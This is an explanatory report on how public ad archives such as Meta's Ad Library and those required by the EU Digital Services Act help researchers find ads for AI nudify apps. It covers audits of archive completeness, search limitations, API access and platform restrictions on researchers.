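# What ad archives can and cannot reveal about the promotion of AI abuse services

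## What is an ad archive, and what does it have to do with AI misuse?

An ad archive is a database of the ads that have run on an online platform. Anyone can search it, including people the advertisers did not mean to reach. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls its archive the Ad Library, and EU law uses the term "repository". Google, TikTok, Snapchat and Microsoft also keep archives.

Ad archives exist so that people can see ads that weren't shown to them. A newspaper prints the same ads in every copy, so somebody who objects to an unlawful ad will soon see it. Instagram shows an ad only to people the advertiser and the platform have picked. Without an archive, a journalist or regulator would see only the ads that appeared in their own feeds.

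Outsiders have used ad archives to look for AI abuse services, which are apps, websites or accounts that sell an AI capability whose main advertised use harms others. The best documented example is the nudify app, which turns an ordinary photo of a real person into a nude or sexual image without needing that person's consent. Many of these services have looked for customers through paid ads on the largest platforms. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, identified thousands of such ads on Meta and Google in about a year.

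### The life of an ad

Suppose a company wants to advertise a nudify app on Instagram as a photo app. On Meta, it needs an ad account and a Page, the public profile the ad appears under. It can also go through a reseller, an agency the platform has authorized to place ads for other businesses. Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026) describes nudify ads that reached Meta's platforms this way.

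Outsiders can see the Page, and the archive adds the date of its creation, its former names, any mergers with other Pages and, for some Pages, the country from which people run it, according to *A Better Way to Learn About Ads on Facebook* by Shukla (2019), a Facebook product manager. The legal identity behind the Page is harder to find. Google and Meta let advertisers verify theirs with company papers or official ID, but many still advertise without doing so, according to *Stress Testing Advertising Repositories* (2026), a comparison of four archives by the Austrian research institute ÖIAT.

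Meta then reviews the ad. According to its *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, the review starts automatically before the ad runs, relies mainly on software and usually ends within 24 hours. It can cover the ad's images, video, text and targeting, as well as the page the ad links to. If Meta finds a violation, it rejects the ad and may restrict the account; the advertiser can then edit the ad or request another review. Meta acknowledges that its review may miss violations, and it can review a live ad again at any time.

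Outsiders cannot see the ads that Meta rejects before they run, because the archive holds only ads that ran. It therefore doesn't show how many ads the review stopped. If it contains a hundred nudify ads, advertisers could have submitted a hundred and ten or a million.

Suppose this ad gets through. The advertiser has already chosen a target audience, for example by age, country or interests, but its budget will seldom cover everyone in that audience, so the platform picks who sees the ad. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) explains that this choice is not random. The platform's software selects viewers based on both the advertiser's stated goal, such as clicks or purchases, and the platform's own aims, such as keeping people on the site longer. Outsiders cannot see how the software makes this selection, but for ads that ran in the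 EU they can see the result afterwards as totals, chiefly the reach, meaning the number of people who saw the ad.

Tapping an ad opens its landing page, which may be a website or an app store entry and often gives the best idea of what the product does. Meta's and Google's archives include the link, so outsiders can follow it. TikTok's did not when ÖIAT tested it in the spring of 2026. The archives record the ad but not the landing page, so an investigator who follows the link sees the page as it is on the day of the visit.

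The ad enters the archive last. Microsoft's *About the Ad Library* gives a delay of 24 to 48 hours after the first "impression", meaning one showing of an ad to one user. Outsiders can then see that the ad exists and, at least in the EU, whether the platform later took it down. A reporter used both kinds of information in 404 Media's *Instagram advertises nonconsensual AI nude apps*. Meta's Ad Library showed that the company had already removed several nudify ads but that others were still running. The ads still running stayed up until the reporter asked Meta about them.

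### From political ads to all ads

Platforms built these archives for political ads, without AI in mind. They did so after the 2016 US presidential election, in which a Russian company, the Internet Research Agency, ran thousands of targeted Facebook ads meant to set Americans against one another. Facebook opened an archive of American political ads on 24 May 2018. Leathern (2018) announced in *Shining a Light on Ads With Political Content* that every ad about elections or political issues would have to carry a "Paid for by" label linking to an archive entry with the ad's budget, the number of people who saw it, and their age, location and gender. Facebook promised to keep the entries for seven years.

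Google and Twitter set up their own archives that summer. In *An Analysis of United States Online Political Advertising Transparency*, Edelson, Dey and colleagues (2019) collected more than 1.3 million ads from the three archives, placed by over 24,000 sponsors who had spent at least $300 million in total. They also found that the companies had different criteria for inclusion. Google archived only ads that featured a federal candidate or officeholder, while Facebook also archived ads about national issues.

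A political ad archive depends on someone deciding which ads are political. Facebook relied first on advertisers to declare their own ads, then on user reports and software to find undeclared ones. Such an archive is no use for finding nudify ads, because even if it worked perfectly, it would include only political ads.

In March 2019 Facebook expanded the archive to include every ad that any Page was running, which made ordinary commercial ads searchable there for the first time. But those ads stayed in the archive only while they ran, and the access that Shukla announced for researchers' own software covered only political and issue ads.

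The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that regulates online platforms and places the heaviest duties on the largest, went further. Article 39 requires very large platforms and search engines to publish an archive of all the ads they show. "Very large" means having more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, or a tenth of its population (*Doing Audits Right?*, 2025). The European Commission's list of these services includes Facebook, Amazon and LinkedIn, as well as Wikimedia, which sells no advertising and so does not have to publish an archive.

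*The EU Digital Services Act* (Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) traces the duty to keep an ad archive back to a 2022 code of practice on disinformation, which covered only political and issue ads. The Act itself extended the duty to all ads and gave it a firmer legal basis, but reduced the storage period from five years to one. Meta opened its European archive to all ads on 17 August 2023, a week before it had to.

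### What Article 39 requires

The first paragraph of the article, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces in full, requires the archive to be searchable and reliable, to allow searches that combine several criteria, and to be open to software through a programming interface (API). The archive must contain no personal data about the people who saw the ads. The platform must make "reasonable efforts" to keep the information accurate and complete, which is a much weaker duty than guaranteeing that it is. Each ad must stay in the archive for as long as it runs and for one year after its last showing.

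The second paragraph lists what each entry must hold:

- what the ad contained and was about, and which product, service or brand it promoted;
- the person or company on whose behalf it ran;
- whoever paid for it, if that was somebody else;
- the dates between which it ran;
- whether the advertiser aimed it at particular groups and, if so, the main criteria for including or leaving out people;
- posts that users have themselves declared to be commercial, such as an influencer's paid endorsement;
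- the total number of people it reached, with figures for each member state where the advertiser targeted particular groups.

This list describes ads and advertisers, but it omits the landing page, any information about the review that let the ad through, and the ad's price, which Facebook's political archive gave from the start. Regulators and researchers approved by a national authority can ask a platform for more under other articles of the DSA, but the general public gets only the list.

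### How long the record lasts

How much an outsider can learn about a nudify ad depends heavily on where the ad ran. Meta's *Ad Library Tools* describes three categories of ads. Political and issue ads stay in the archive for seven years, whether or not they are still running. Ads with at least one impression in the EU or its associated territories stay for a year after their last impression. All others, including ordinary commercial ads that ran only in the United States, are searchable only while they are active. The United Kingdom's version has also included all types of ad from the past year, according to NetLab UFRJ's *Threads*, while Brazil's holds little beyond political ads.

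If our imaginary company advertised for four days only in Ohio, a researcher who searched on the fifth day would find nothing. If a single user in Portugal also saw the ad, the record would last another year. American researchers of nudify ads rely on these EU records. *Broken Promises*, an investigation by the US watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, could name the advertiser and payer behind a large set of ads for AI apps because those ads had run in the EU, where Meta has to disclose both.

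The United States has no equivalent of Article 39. The Honest Ads Act would have forced platforms to publish targeting information, but Congress never passed it. Even Meta's seven-year archive of political ads began losing its oldest American entries in May 2025.

### Selling abuse and using AI to deceive

Discussions of AI and advertising tend to conflate ads that sell AI abuse services with ads that use AI to deceive viewers. The second kind includes fabricated videos in which a celebrity recommends an investment, and the AI-made promotions of bogus health products that the Irish Examiner's *Fake AI-generated ads are on the rise* found on TikTok.

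Nudify ads differ from deceptive ads partly in who is harmed. A deceptive ad harms its viewer, but the viewer of a nudify ad may get exactly the images he paid for, while the harm falls on a third person who never saw the ad and has no reason to report it. The evidence is also in a different place. A good copy of a fake endorsement is most of what an investigator needs, because the offence is in the ad. With a nudify app the offence is in the product, so somebody may have to examine the app. The Tech Transparency Project did this for 210 Facebook pages that ran ads for face-swap and other AI apps through one reseller, and verified that 43 had advertised apps able to undress women. Some apps with this capability may not be advertised mainly for that use, so a count by capability can be higher than a count of AI abuse services in the strict sense.

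The two kinds of ad overlap. One app in Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* advertised itself with fabricated footage of a famous actress. But deceptive ads are relevant here mainly because researchers have studied them, and political ads, for longer and have tested the archives with them. For instance, some of ÖIAT's evidence on the reliability of Meta's archive came from a study of online fraud. An archive that loses track of scam ads is unlikely to keep a perfect record of nudify ads.

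### The rules, and two tests

Meta requires ads to follow its general content rules, and its *Adult Sexual Exploitation* policy forbids promoting apps or services, including AI ones, that offer to make intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies even if the post or ad contains no such image. A separate policy, *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity*, governs what an ad may show, so an ad for a nudify app that shows only a clothed person can comply with the nudity policy and still violate the exploitation policy.

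Meta said in *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025) that the explicit ban was more than a year old, and announced a lawsuit in Hong Kong against the firm behind one group of such apps. Its head of women's safety policy, Cindy Southworth, repeated the ban to reporters in July 2026.

Google has enforced a similar rule since 30 May 2024. Google's *Sexually explicit content* lists an ad for a site or app that claims to generate deepfake pornography as an example of a forbidden ad, so the rule also covers tools that don't work. Google treats violations as "egregious" and suspends the account without warning. TikTok's advertising rules ban AI nudify apps by name, according to Business Insider's *TikTok ran ads for AI apps that let users undress strangers*.

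Because platforms ban nudify ads outright, these ads make a good test case for ad archives. An investigator who finds one in an archive doesn't need to argue about taste or context to show that it should not have run. For these ads, an archive has to let outsiders see both the promotion and how the platform applies its rules to it.

An ad archive can let people find ads while they run without showing which ones the platform later removed or what they contained. In the United States, anyone can find an ordinary commercial ad on Meta while it runs. Once it stops, it disappears from the archive, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta removed it for breaking the rules or its budget ran out. In the EU, a notice giving the reason for removal stays in the archive, but the DSA requires the platform to delete the ad's content and the names of its advertiser and payer from the entry. Outsiders may therefore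 learn that the platform removed an ad without learning what it was.

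## How many of the ads that ran can be found in the archives?

A removal notice helps only if the archive has an entry for the ad. Nobody outside a platform has a full list of the ads that ran on it, so outsiders use a sample to estimate the archive's completeness, meaning the share of ads that ran for which it has a record.

To get that sample, known as an independent sample, someone records ads as they appear in people's feeds, without using the archive. The auditor gives the platform time to archive the ads, then looks each one up and counts those that are missing. If the archive has 90 of 100 sampled ads, the auditor estimates that it is 90% complete. The sample can't come from the archive itself because it would then include no missing ads.

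Matching an ad seen in a feed to its entry in the archive is the hard part. The auditor needs a detail that appears in both, such as an ID number, a video or the advertiser's exact name. Without one, the auditor can't find the ad, even if the platform archived it properly.

### Seven months of ads in Germany

*A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent figures. It uses ads that volunteers in Germany recorded through Who Targets Me, a browser extension for auditing online ads, especially political ones. The extension detects an ad on the page, copies it, and opens the notice explaining why the user is seeing it.

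The team studied ads on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X from September 2024 to March 2025. Each month it randomly selected 500 ads per platform, or 3,500 per platform in total, from those shown to volunteers who had seen at least 20 ads. Its main question was whether the archives describe an ad's targeting correctly, and the match rates come from the preliminary step of finding the ads in the archives.

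On Meta's platforms, the team could look for ads by ID number, and it had valid IDs for 351 Facebook ads and 438 Instagram ads. The Ad Library held 181 of the Facebook ads and 399 of the Instagram ads, so it was missing 48% of the Facebook ads and 9% of the Instagram ads.

Chance could shift these figures a little. The usual 95% confidence interval for a miss rate p in a sample of n ads is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). On Facebook, p is 170/351, or 0.484, and the square root is 0.027, so the interval is 43% to 54%. For Instagram it is 6% to 12%. These intervals are far apart, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the two platforms.

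The true uncertainty is larger than these intervals show. The formula assumes that each ad was drawn independently, but many of the ads may come from one volunteer or one advertiser. People who install an auditing tool are also unlikely to be typical users. A browser extension can't record ads in phone apps, so the sample excludes any ad that ran only there.

X has no ID that links an ad directly to its archive entry, so the team took the advertiser's name from the notice, downloaded the archive's file for that advertiser and period, and looked for the number of the promoted post. The team found archive entries for the advertisers behind 2,190 of the sampled ads and matched 1,458 of those ads, a miss rate of 33% (31% to 35%). It found no archive entries for the advertisers behind the other 1,310. Counting those ads as misses would raise the rate to 58%.

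Matching ads was even harder in Google's archive. Some of the recorded ads had a video's ID in their web address, so the team searched advertisers' archive pages for thumbnail images with the same ID. This produced 806 possible matches, but many were ambiguous, and the team could tie only 189 ads, about 5% of the YouTube sample, to a single entry.

### Why a lookup can fail

Most of the failures to match YouTube ads probably come from the matching method, because the recorded ads and the archive had so little information in common. The YouTube figure therefore doesn't show that 95% of the ads were missing from the archive.

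Failed matching may also account for some of the Facebook misses. Facebook has in the past given the same ad two numbers, an ad ID and an archive ID, and Edelson and colleagues had to scrape the archive's website in 2018 to convert one to the other. If the browser extension sometimes picked up a number that the archive does not use, some archived ads would have been counted as missing. If this happened with half of the 170 Facebook misses, completeness would be 76% instead of 52%. Benzaamia and colleagues could not determine the cause of the misses.

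The team looked up the ads within a year of their delivery, so it could rule out expiry. The remaining explanations on the archive's side were that some ads never enter it or that platforms sometimes delete entries early.

An ad that the platform took down can also look like one it never archived, because the DSA requires the platform to remove the ad's content and the advertiser's name from the archive entry. An auditor who has the ad's number may still find the rest of the entry, but one who has to search by video or advertiser name, as the team did on Google and X, has nothing left to match. This probably matters little for a sample of ordinary ads. But platforms are supposed to remove nudify ads, so an audit that matched them by content would count an ad as missing whenever the platform had correctly taken it down.

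An auditor can remove much of this doubt by buying an ad, because a buyer knows the ad's details and knows that it ran. Benzaamia and colleagues bought one YouTube campaign, aimed at France, to see how Google's archive would describe its targeting. The campaign appeared in the archive, which is reassuring but is only one case. They planned the same test on X, but advertiser verification took months and X had still not approved them when the study ended.

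### The same test with other methods

An older audit used no ID numbers at all. For Mozilla's *Full Disclosure* (2024), the organization behind the Firefox browser worked with the research firm CheckFirst. In December 2023 and January 2024 they captured 100 random ads on each platform, waited 24 hours, and then searched the archive for each ad by keyword or advertiser. Four of their platforms also appear in the German study:

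| Platform | Found by name or keyword, winter 2023–24 | Found by shared identifier, ads from September 2024 to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 65% | 52% |
| Instagram | 83% | 91% |
| X | 100% | 67% |
| YouTube | 100% | 5% |

The audits' results for YouTube differ greatly, which supports the suspicion that the German study's matching failed there. A person who searches for an advertiser can recognize a video on sight, while a program needs a number to identify it. The difference on X is harder to interpret. Finding 100 ads out of 100 is very unlikely if a third are missing from the archive, so either X's archive got worse within a year or the later method missed many ads that were in it.

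Both audits found a smaller share of the Facebook ads than of the Instagram ads, although Meta keeps both platforms' ads in one archive. Faulty ID numbers cannot explain the gap in Mozilla's audit, which did not use ID numbers. Facebook ads probably go missing more often than Instagram ads, but the size of the gap remains unclear.

Mozilla's testers looked for ads in each platform's archive and found all of those from LinkedIn and Snapchat and 99 of the 100 from AliExpress. They found 87% on Pinterest, 83% on TikTok, about 75% on Bing and 67% on Google Search. They had trouble with every ad on Booking.com because the archive was full of near-identical entries. They could not run the test on Zalando.

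Mozilla offered two explanations, other than missing records, for the Google Search ads that testers could not find in Google's archive. Some ads take 48 to 72 hours to appear there, and the testers had waited 24. Google also assembles some search ads from interchangeable headlines, images and links, so the version a user saw may be one of many. The miss rate therefore depends on whether the auditor counts a different combination as the same ad.

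Snapchat had a perfect score from Mozilla but did much worse in the spring of 2026, when ÖIAT took ads from the feeds of Meta, TikTok, Google and Snapchat and searched for them in the archives. In March, ÖIAT found hardly any of the Snapchat ads, and the few entries it found showed the ad but none of the other information that the DSA requires. After Snapchat updated its archive in April, the entries included dates, payers and reach, and searching improved considerably, but ÖIAT still could not find most of the ads from the feed.

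ÖIAT published no counts for these tests, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for "most". Snapchat's search accepts only an advertiser's exact username, which may explain some of the failures, but Mozilla had earlier found everything despite the same restriction.

For TikTok, ÖIAT draws partly on an audit by the German think tank interface (formerly Stiftung Neue Verantwortung), summarized in *TikTok's Impact on Consumer Rights* (Hohlfeld, Hess and colleagues, 2024). According to ÖIAT, the audit found that obvious search terms often failed to bring up relevant ads in TikTok's archive. This finding concerns search and gives no miss rate, but it weakens any completeness audit that relies on keywords, because the auditor cannot tell whether an ad is absent or the search engine failed to return it. Mozilla cites the same project as evidence of a gap in the records themselves, because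 very few TikTok users declared their paid posts as commercial, and undeclared posts do not reach the part of the archive meant for them.

### Ads that come and go

An audit shows what an archive contained on the day it was checked. ÖIAT reports that ads that were once in Meta's archive may later disappear, and cites indications that some of these disappearances are deliberate. Researchers found that ads were disappearing as soon as the first archives opened.

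In 2018 Edelson and colleagues searched Facebook's political archive for 33,308 ads that the American newsroom ProPublica had collected from volunteers' browsers. They found 18,010, or 54%. However, their copy of the archive held only about 75% of its ads, so they would have missed about a quarter of the sample even if the archive had been complete. Dividing 54 by 75 gives a corrected estimate of 72%, but this assumes that the copy was representative of the archive. It probably was not, since it covered only 49% of the Pages that had run political ads. Some of ProPublica's ads may also not have counted as political under Facebook's rules, so they would not have belonged in the archive.

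*A Security Analysis of the Facebook Ad Library* (2020), a follow-up by Edelson, Lauinger and McCoy, compared the political ads that researchers could download through Facebook's API with Facebook's own report of how many ads each Page had run. The report listed about 3.69 million ads up to 1 June 2019. The researchers could not download 16,160 of them, despite repeated attempts. They also had copies of 7,817 ads that Facebook had since withdrawn.

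These shares, 0.4% and 0.2%, are small. But when the researchers told Facebook about missing ads, it restored 46,210 that it had excluded by mistake. Advertisers had spent at least $7.4 million on them. An outage later made 40% of the archive inaccessible. Facebook did not announce it, and researchers discovered it themselves.

The researchers traced the missing ads to several causes. A software bug hid the ads of some deleted Pages. Facebook had exempted news publishers from the archive, including their old ads, and had retroactively granted a grace period to undeclared ads from the archive's first weeks. In other cases the advertiser had apparently disputed the political label and won. One of the researchers reviewed 300 of the withdrawn ads and judged that 79% did not belong in a political archive, but some of the rest came from political candidates' campaigns.

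The bug is the most worrying of these for anyone who studies AI abuse services, because Pages that promote nudify apps are likely to be deleted, and the bug would then hide their ads.

Comparing an archive with older copies of itself is inexpensive and needs no volunteers, but it can only reveal ads that were in the archive at some point. *Facebook Ads Monitor* (Silva, Vaz de Melo and colleagues, 2020), which used both approaches to study the 2018 Brazilian election, shows how many ads this can miss.

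To copy the political archive, they ran an empty search, which at the time returned everything, and repeated this 11 times between August 2018 and December 2019. Each new round added an average of 2.63% to their collection. As a check, they searched for a hundred random words from Wikipedia, which added 2.59% in total. They believed they had nearly everything but could not be sure, because ads appeared and disappeared every day.

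The researchers also persuaded more than 2,000 people to install a browser extension, and 715 of them used it actively. A program trained to recognize political ads picked out 835 of 38,110 ads from the election period. The researchers checked 300 of the 835 by hand and found that 19 were clearly not political. None of the 835 carried the official label, and only 34 had the same text as any ad in the archive. The collection had looked almost complete by the first method, but the second revealed hundreds of ads that it could never have contained, because the advertisers had not declared them. An archive of all ads, rather than only declared political ones, avoids this particular gap.

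### Estimating the ads nobody found

Researchers who look for nudify ads seldom have an independent sample that would show how many ads their searches missed. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can sometimes estimate that number. To count the fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, put them back and fish again. If a large share of the second catch is marked, the first catch must have included a large share of the lake's fish.

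Here is the same reasoning for ads, with invented numbers. One search of an archive finds 200 relevant ads. A second search, made in a different way, finds 150, and 60 of those were also in the first set. The first search thus found 60 of the second search's 150 ads, or 40%. If it found 40% of all relevant ads, and it found 200, there must be 200/0.4 = 500 in total. The general formula is

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

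where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each search found and m is the number that both found. The two searches together found 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different ads, so the estimate is that 210 remain unseen. With an overlap this small the result is rough, and a 95% interval runs from about 420 to 580.

The calculation depends on the searches being independent, meaning that an ad found by one is no more likely than any other ad to be found by the other. Two searches of the same archive rarely meet this condition, because both tend to find ads with explicit text and miss ads that show only a vague slogan over a video.

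Suppose there are 1,000 relevant ads, and half of them have no searchable text, so neither search can find them. Among the other 500, the searches work independently and find 200 and 150 ads, with 60 in common. The formula again gives 500, and a researcher could not tell from these counts that another 500 ads exist. The method estimates how many ads the two searches could have found between them, so it leaves out any ad that both are bound to miss.

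Less extreme cases also lower the estimate. Suppose there are 500 ads, all of them searchable, and two searches find 200 and 150. If both tend to find the same explicit ads, they might share 100 results instead of the 60 expected by chance, and the formula gives 200 × 150 / 100 = 300. The estimate is too high when the searches tend to find different ads, for instance because one uses German words and the other French. With only 20 ads in common, it would be 1,500. Searches that miss the same ads are the more common problem, so it is safer to treat a capture-recapture figure from two keyword searches as a minimum.

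Collecting ads from volunteers' browsers is a better second method, because an ad can appear in someone's feed whether or not it has searchable text. The audits described above are capture-recapture studies, with the archive as one sample and the volunteers' ads as the other. If an archive holds 1,000 ads of some type, including 80% of those the volunteers recorded, then about 1,000/0.8 = 1,250 ads of that type ran.

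However, the sample has to consist of the right type of ad. A miss rate for all German Instagram ads may not hold for nudify ads, which advertisers may disguise and platforms try to remove, and none of these audits reported a separate rate for them. Measuring one would take a great many volunteers. About 100 recorded nudify ads would be enough to estimate the miss rate to within ten percentage points either way. If one ad in 10,000 were a nudify ad (again an invented number), volunteers would have to record a million ads to collect 100. The 715 active volunteers in Brazil recorded 239,000 ads in seven and a half months, which would include about 24 nudify ads at that rate.

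## How do researchers search the archives, and what gets in their way?

A search can miss relevant ads that an archive holds. The share of them it returns is its search recall. If an archive holds 200 nudify ads and a search returns 50, the recall is 25%. Multiplying recall by the archive's completeness gives the share of all the ads that ran that the search has found. If those 200 ads are 80% of the nudify ads that ran, the search has found 0.80 × 0.25 = 20% of the total.

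Recall depends first on what the search box accepts.

### Searching by words and searching by name

Visitors can search Meta's and TikTok's archives by keyword or advertiser name and narrow the results by country, date and type of ad. ÖIAT notes that Meta also has filters for language, media type and whether the ad is still running. Google accepts only an advertiser's name or a web address, and Snapchat only an exact username. X shows no ad data on its website. Visitors choose an advertiser, a country and a period, and then download a file, according to NetLab UFRJ's *X/Twitter*, part of a comparison of platforms by a lab at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro.

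| Archive | Search by words in the ad | Search by name |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Yes, and by the ad's ID number |
| TikTok | Yes, but often misses relevant ads | Yes |
| Google | No | Yes, and by web address |
| Snapchat | No | Exact username only |
| X | No | One file per advertiser |

Suppose a journalist in Vienna hears that somebody is advertising a nudify app but knows neither the app's name nor the company's. In Meta's archive, she can select Austria and search for a phrase describing what such apps do. Most of the results will be harmless photo editors, but one may be the app she wants, and its entry will show the Page's name and a link to the landing page. The same phrase won't work in Google's archive, which can be searched only by name or website address. Once she has a name or address from Meta, she can enter it on Google to see whether the company advertised there too.

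Google's archive can therefore help extend an investigation, but it is a poor place to start one. If the company uses another name and another website on Google, the journalist won't find it. It is also risky to compare platforms by the number of nudify ads that outsiders have found on each, because a low count on Google may only mean that researchers had fewer names to look up. Mozilla complained in 2024 that Google's archive had no keyword search after six years, and NetLab UFRJ's *YouTube* reports that it still had none in late 2025.

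### Why keyword searches miss ads

According to Meta's *Ad Library API*, the documentation for the archive's programming interface, keyword search covers an ad's written text, words in its images, speech in its videos and the button that viewers press. A search can therefore find an ad whose only revealing words are spoken in a video, but it will miss an ad that relies on pictures alone.

Meta doesn't translate search terms, so an English search will miss an ad in Hungarian. The interface treats a space as "and" and has no "or", so each synonym needs its own search. Five synonyms in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take 120 searches, each limited to 100 characters.

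ÖIAT found that searching Meta's archive for phrases copied from an ad's text does not reliably bring up that ad. Obvious search terms also often failed on TikTok, whose archive shows the video but leaves out its description and hashtags. Searchers would be most likely to try words from the description and hashtags, so their absence may explain some of the failures.

Meta's archive also allows searches by Page, so a researcher can roughly estimate the recall of her keywords. She picks Pages that she knows have run nudify ads, lists all their nudify ads, and checks how many her keywords return. If the Pages ran 80 nudify ads and the keywords return 20 of them, recall for these Pages is 25%. But if she found the Pages with the same keywords, the estimate will be too high, because her sample will leave out Pages that never use those words.

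### Websites and programming interfaces

Anyone can use most of the archives' websites for free and without an account. In the winter of 2023–24, however, AliExpress required an account, and its anti-bot software blocked Mozilla's testers several times. A website is fine for reading a few dozen ads, but to collect thousands, researchers need an API so that their software can send the queries and store the results.

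Meta's API is free, but users must first confirm their identity and location with an official document. Mozilla's *Methods*, which describes how Mozilla collected European political ads in 2019, reports that this took about 11 days, including the time for a code to arrive by post.

The API also covers fewer ads than the website. According to Meta's documentation, it returns ads that reached no one in the EU only if they are about politics or social issues. NetLab UFRJ found that ads shown in the UK were also available through the API. A commercial ad running only in the United States therefore appears on the website but cannot be downloaded from the API.

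One request to Meta's API can cover up to ten Pages, so checking the 210 Pages that the Tech Transparency Project examined would take 21 requests each time, and more if the results run over several screens. Meta returns an error if a program sends too many requests. The documentation gives no figure for the limit, so researchers cannot work out beforehand how long a large collection will take. The API returns only active ads by default, so a researcher who forgets to change this setting will miss every ad that has ended.

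Researchers can download Meta's records of EU ads in a structured form only through the API, because the website has no export function for them. However, NetLab UFRJ found that only the website can look up a single ad by its ID number. This is a serious inconvenience for completeness audits, which may start from hundreds of ID numbers.

Google's interface has the opposite weakness, since it lets a program list a great many ads without retrieving their content. Google publishes its European ad records as a dataset on BigQuery, its cloud database, which anyone with a Google Cloud project can query for free. Each record has a link to the ad's page on the archive website instead of the ad's content. NetLab UFRJ extracted records of ads shown in the EU from June 2023 to November 2025, and the field for the payer was empty in 91 of the 100 records that the lab checked.

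Google provides this access for ads shown in the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Google says in *Ads transparency* that it may give regulators similar access to data on ads shown elsewhere. NetLab UFRJ found that researchers could download only political ads for the UK. It also found that outside Europe and Turkey, the archive's website includes only advertisers that Google has verified. Anyone in Brazil who searches for the company behind a nudify ad will therefore find no entry if the company is unverified, even if the ad ran in Brazil.

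On Snapchat and X, the interfaces hardly worked. NetLab UFRJ's *Snapchat* reports that Snapchat's API kept returning errors for too many requests, although the lab tested it before Snapchat updated its archive in April 2026. In December 2025, the lab tried to download ads that Amazon, Apple and Netflix had run on X in France, Germany and Belgium, for periods from a single day to a year. Every file contained only column headings. NetLab UFRJ's *Results* calls such tools "merely performative transparency".

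The fault in X's files was probably not there from the start, since Benzaamia and colleagues used them to match more than a thousand ads from late 2024 and early 2025. It may also be fixed by now, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the European Commission approved X's plan for complying with the law.

X also has an API for ads, but only researchers whom X approves under Article 40 of the DSA can use it. This restriction seems to conflict with Article 39, which requires a public API. NetLab UFRJ applied for access in October 2025. After several reminders, X refused in December and gave no reason.

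Researchers who cannot get data through an API could scrape it, using a program that opens the website and copies the data. Meta's terms of service forbid the automated collection of data from its products without permission. Researchers who break these terms can lose their accounts, as happened to a team at New York University.

### What happened to Ad Observer

Browser extensions such as Who Targets Me don't need to search an archive, but they still depend on the platform because it controls the pages they read. In January 2019 Facebook changed its site, and extensions run by ProPublica, Mozilla and Who Targets Me could no longer collect the explanations of why users were seeing particular ads.

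Ad Observer was a browser extension from New York University's Cybersecurity for Democracy project, which Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy led. They had already shown that ads were missing from Facebook's political archive. From 2020 on, thousands of volunteers used the extension to send the team copies of the political ads they saw and Facebook's explanations of the targeting. In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Facebook demanded that the team stop.

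The team refused, and on 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. Facebook said that scraping broke its terms and endangered users' privacy, and that an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required it to prevent unauthorized access to user data.

Neither reason held up well. Two days later Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The privacy complaint concerned people who had not installed the extension, but the researchers replied that these were advertisers, whose names Facebook published next to their ads. Mozilla had reviewed the extension's code before recommending it and found that it didn't collect personal posts or information about friends.

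When Facebook disabled the accounts, the team also lost access to the Ad Library's API and to CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for studying public posts, both of which the researchers had used in other projects. Anyone who audits an archive through a platform account runs the same risk, because the company being audited can disable the account. The same month, the German group AlgorithmWatch announced that it had shut down its study of Instagram, which also relied on a browser extension, after Facebook threatened it with further action.

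Who Targets Me has continued, and it supplied the ads for the German audit.

### Keeping copies

Researchers with API access often copy whole sections of an archive to search the records with their own software. Mozilla ran a program every day in 2019 to collect new political ads. Meta's API returned 25 ads at a time by default, and Mozilla found that an undocumented setting could raise this number.

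Ready-made software has since made such collections easier. *Facebook Ad Library API*, a chapter of an online textbook, demonstrates Radlibrary, a package for the statistical language R. Its example searches for British political ads that mention housing. The search is limited to one week in November 2021 because a longer period would have returned too many ads.

Some people publish their copies. *Facebook Ad Library Copy*, by a developer who goes by lejo1, describes a searchable copy of Meta's political archive, with ads shown in the EU added from 17 August 2023. Such a copy can preserve ads that have left the official archive after the one-year limit. But it can contain only what the API returned, and it lasts only as long as its owner pays for storage.

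Researchers studying a handful of ads need only save a dated snapshot of each archive entry and its landing page, ideally on the day they find the ad, before a takedown removes its content from the entry. Nudify ads need more careful storage than other ads because some show real people who never agreed to appear.

### CrowdTangle and the political archives

CrowdTangle, which Facebook bought in 2016, let journalists and researchers search public posts on Facebook and Instagram and follow how they spread. This was useful for studying unpaid promotion, which no ad archive records. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, discusses this closure alongside X's withdrawal of free research access in 2023 and argues that independent evidence has become harder to get just as governments need more of it.

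Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, which is harder to access and use. According to NetLab UFRJ, researchers who use its API must work inside a closed computing environment and can take out only aggregated results. They also need Meta's approval for the analytical models they run. Access through an academic archive has carried fees since January 2026, while Meta's own environment is free. The library also leaves out pages with few followers unless Meta has verified them, so a new account that promotes a nudify app would probably be missing.

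Platforms can also weaken an archive when they stop selling a type of ad. Meta stopped running political, electoral and social issue ads in the EU on 6 October 2025. It blamed a new EU regulation on political advertising, which it considered unworkable, in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025). Google also banned political ads there.

After banning political ads in the EU, Google removed the function for exporting them from its archive's website. NetLab UFRJ queried the BigQuery dataset and got EU ads going back to 2023, but the political ones were not labeled. A researcher studying political ads from a past German election would have to already know the advertisers' names or sort through ads of every kind.

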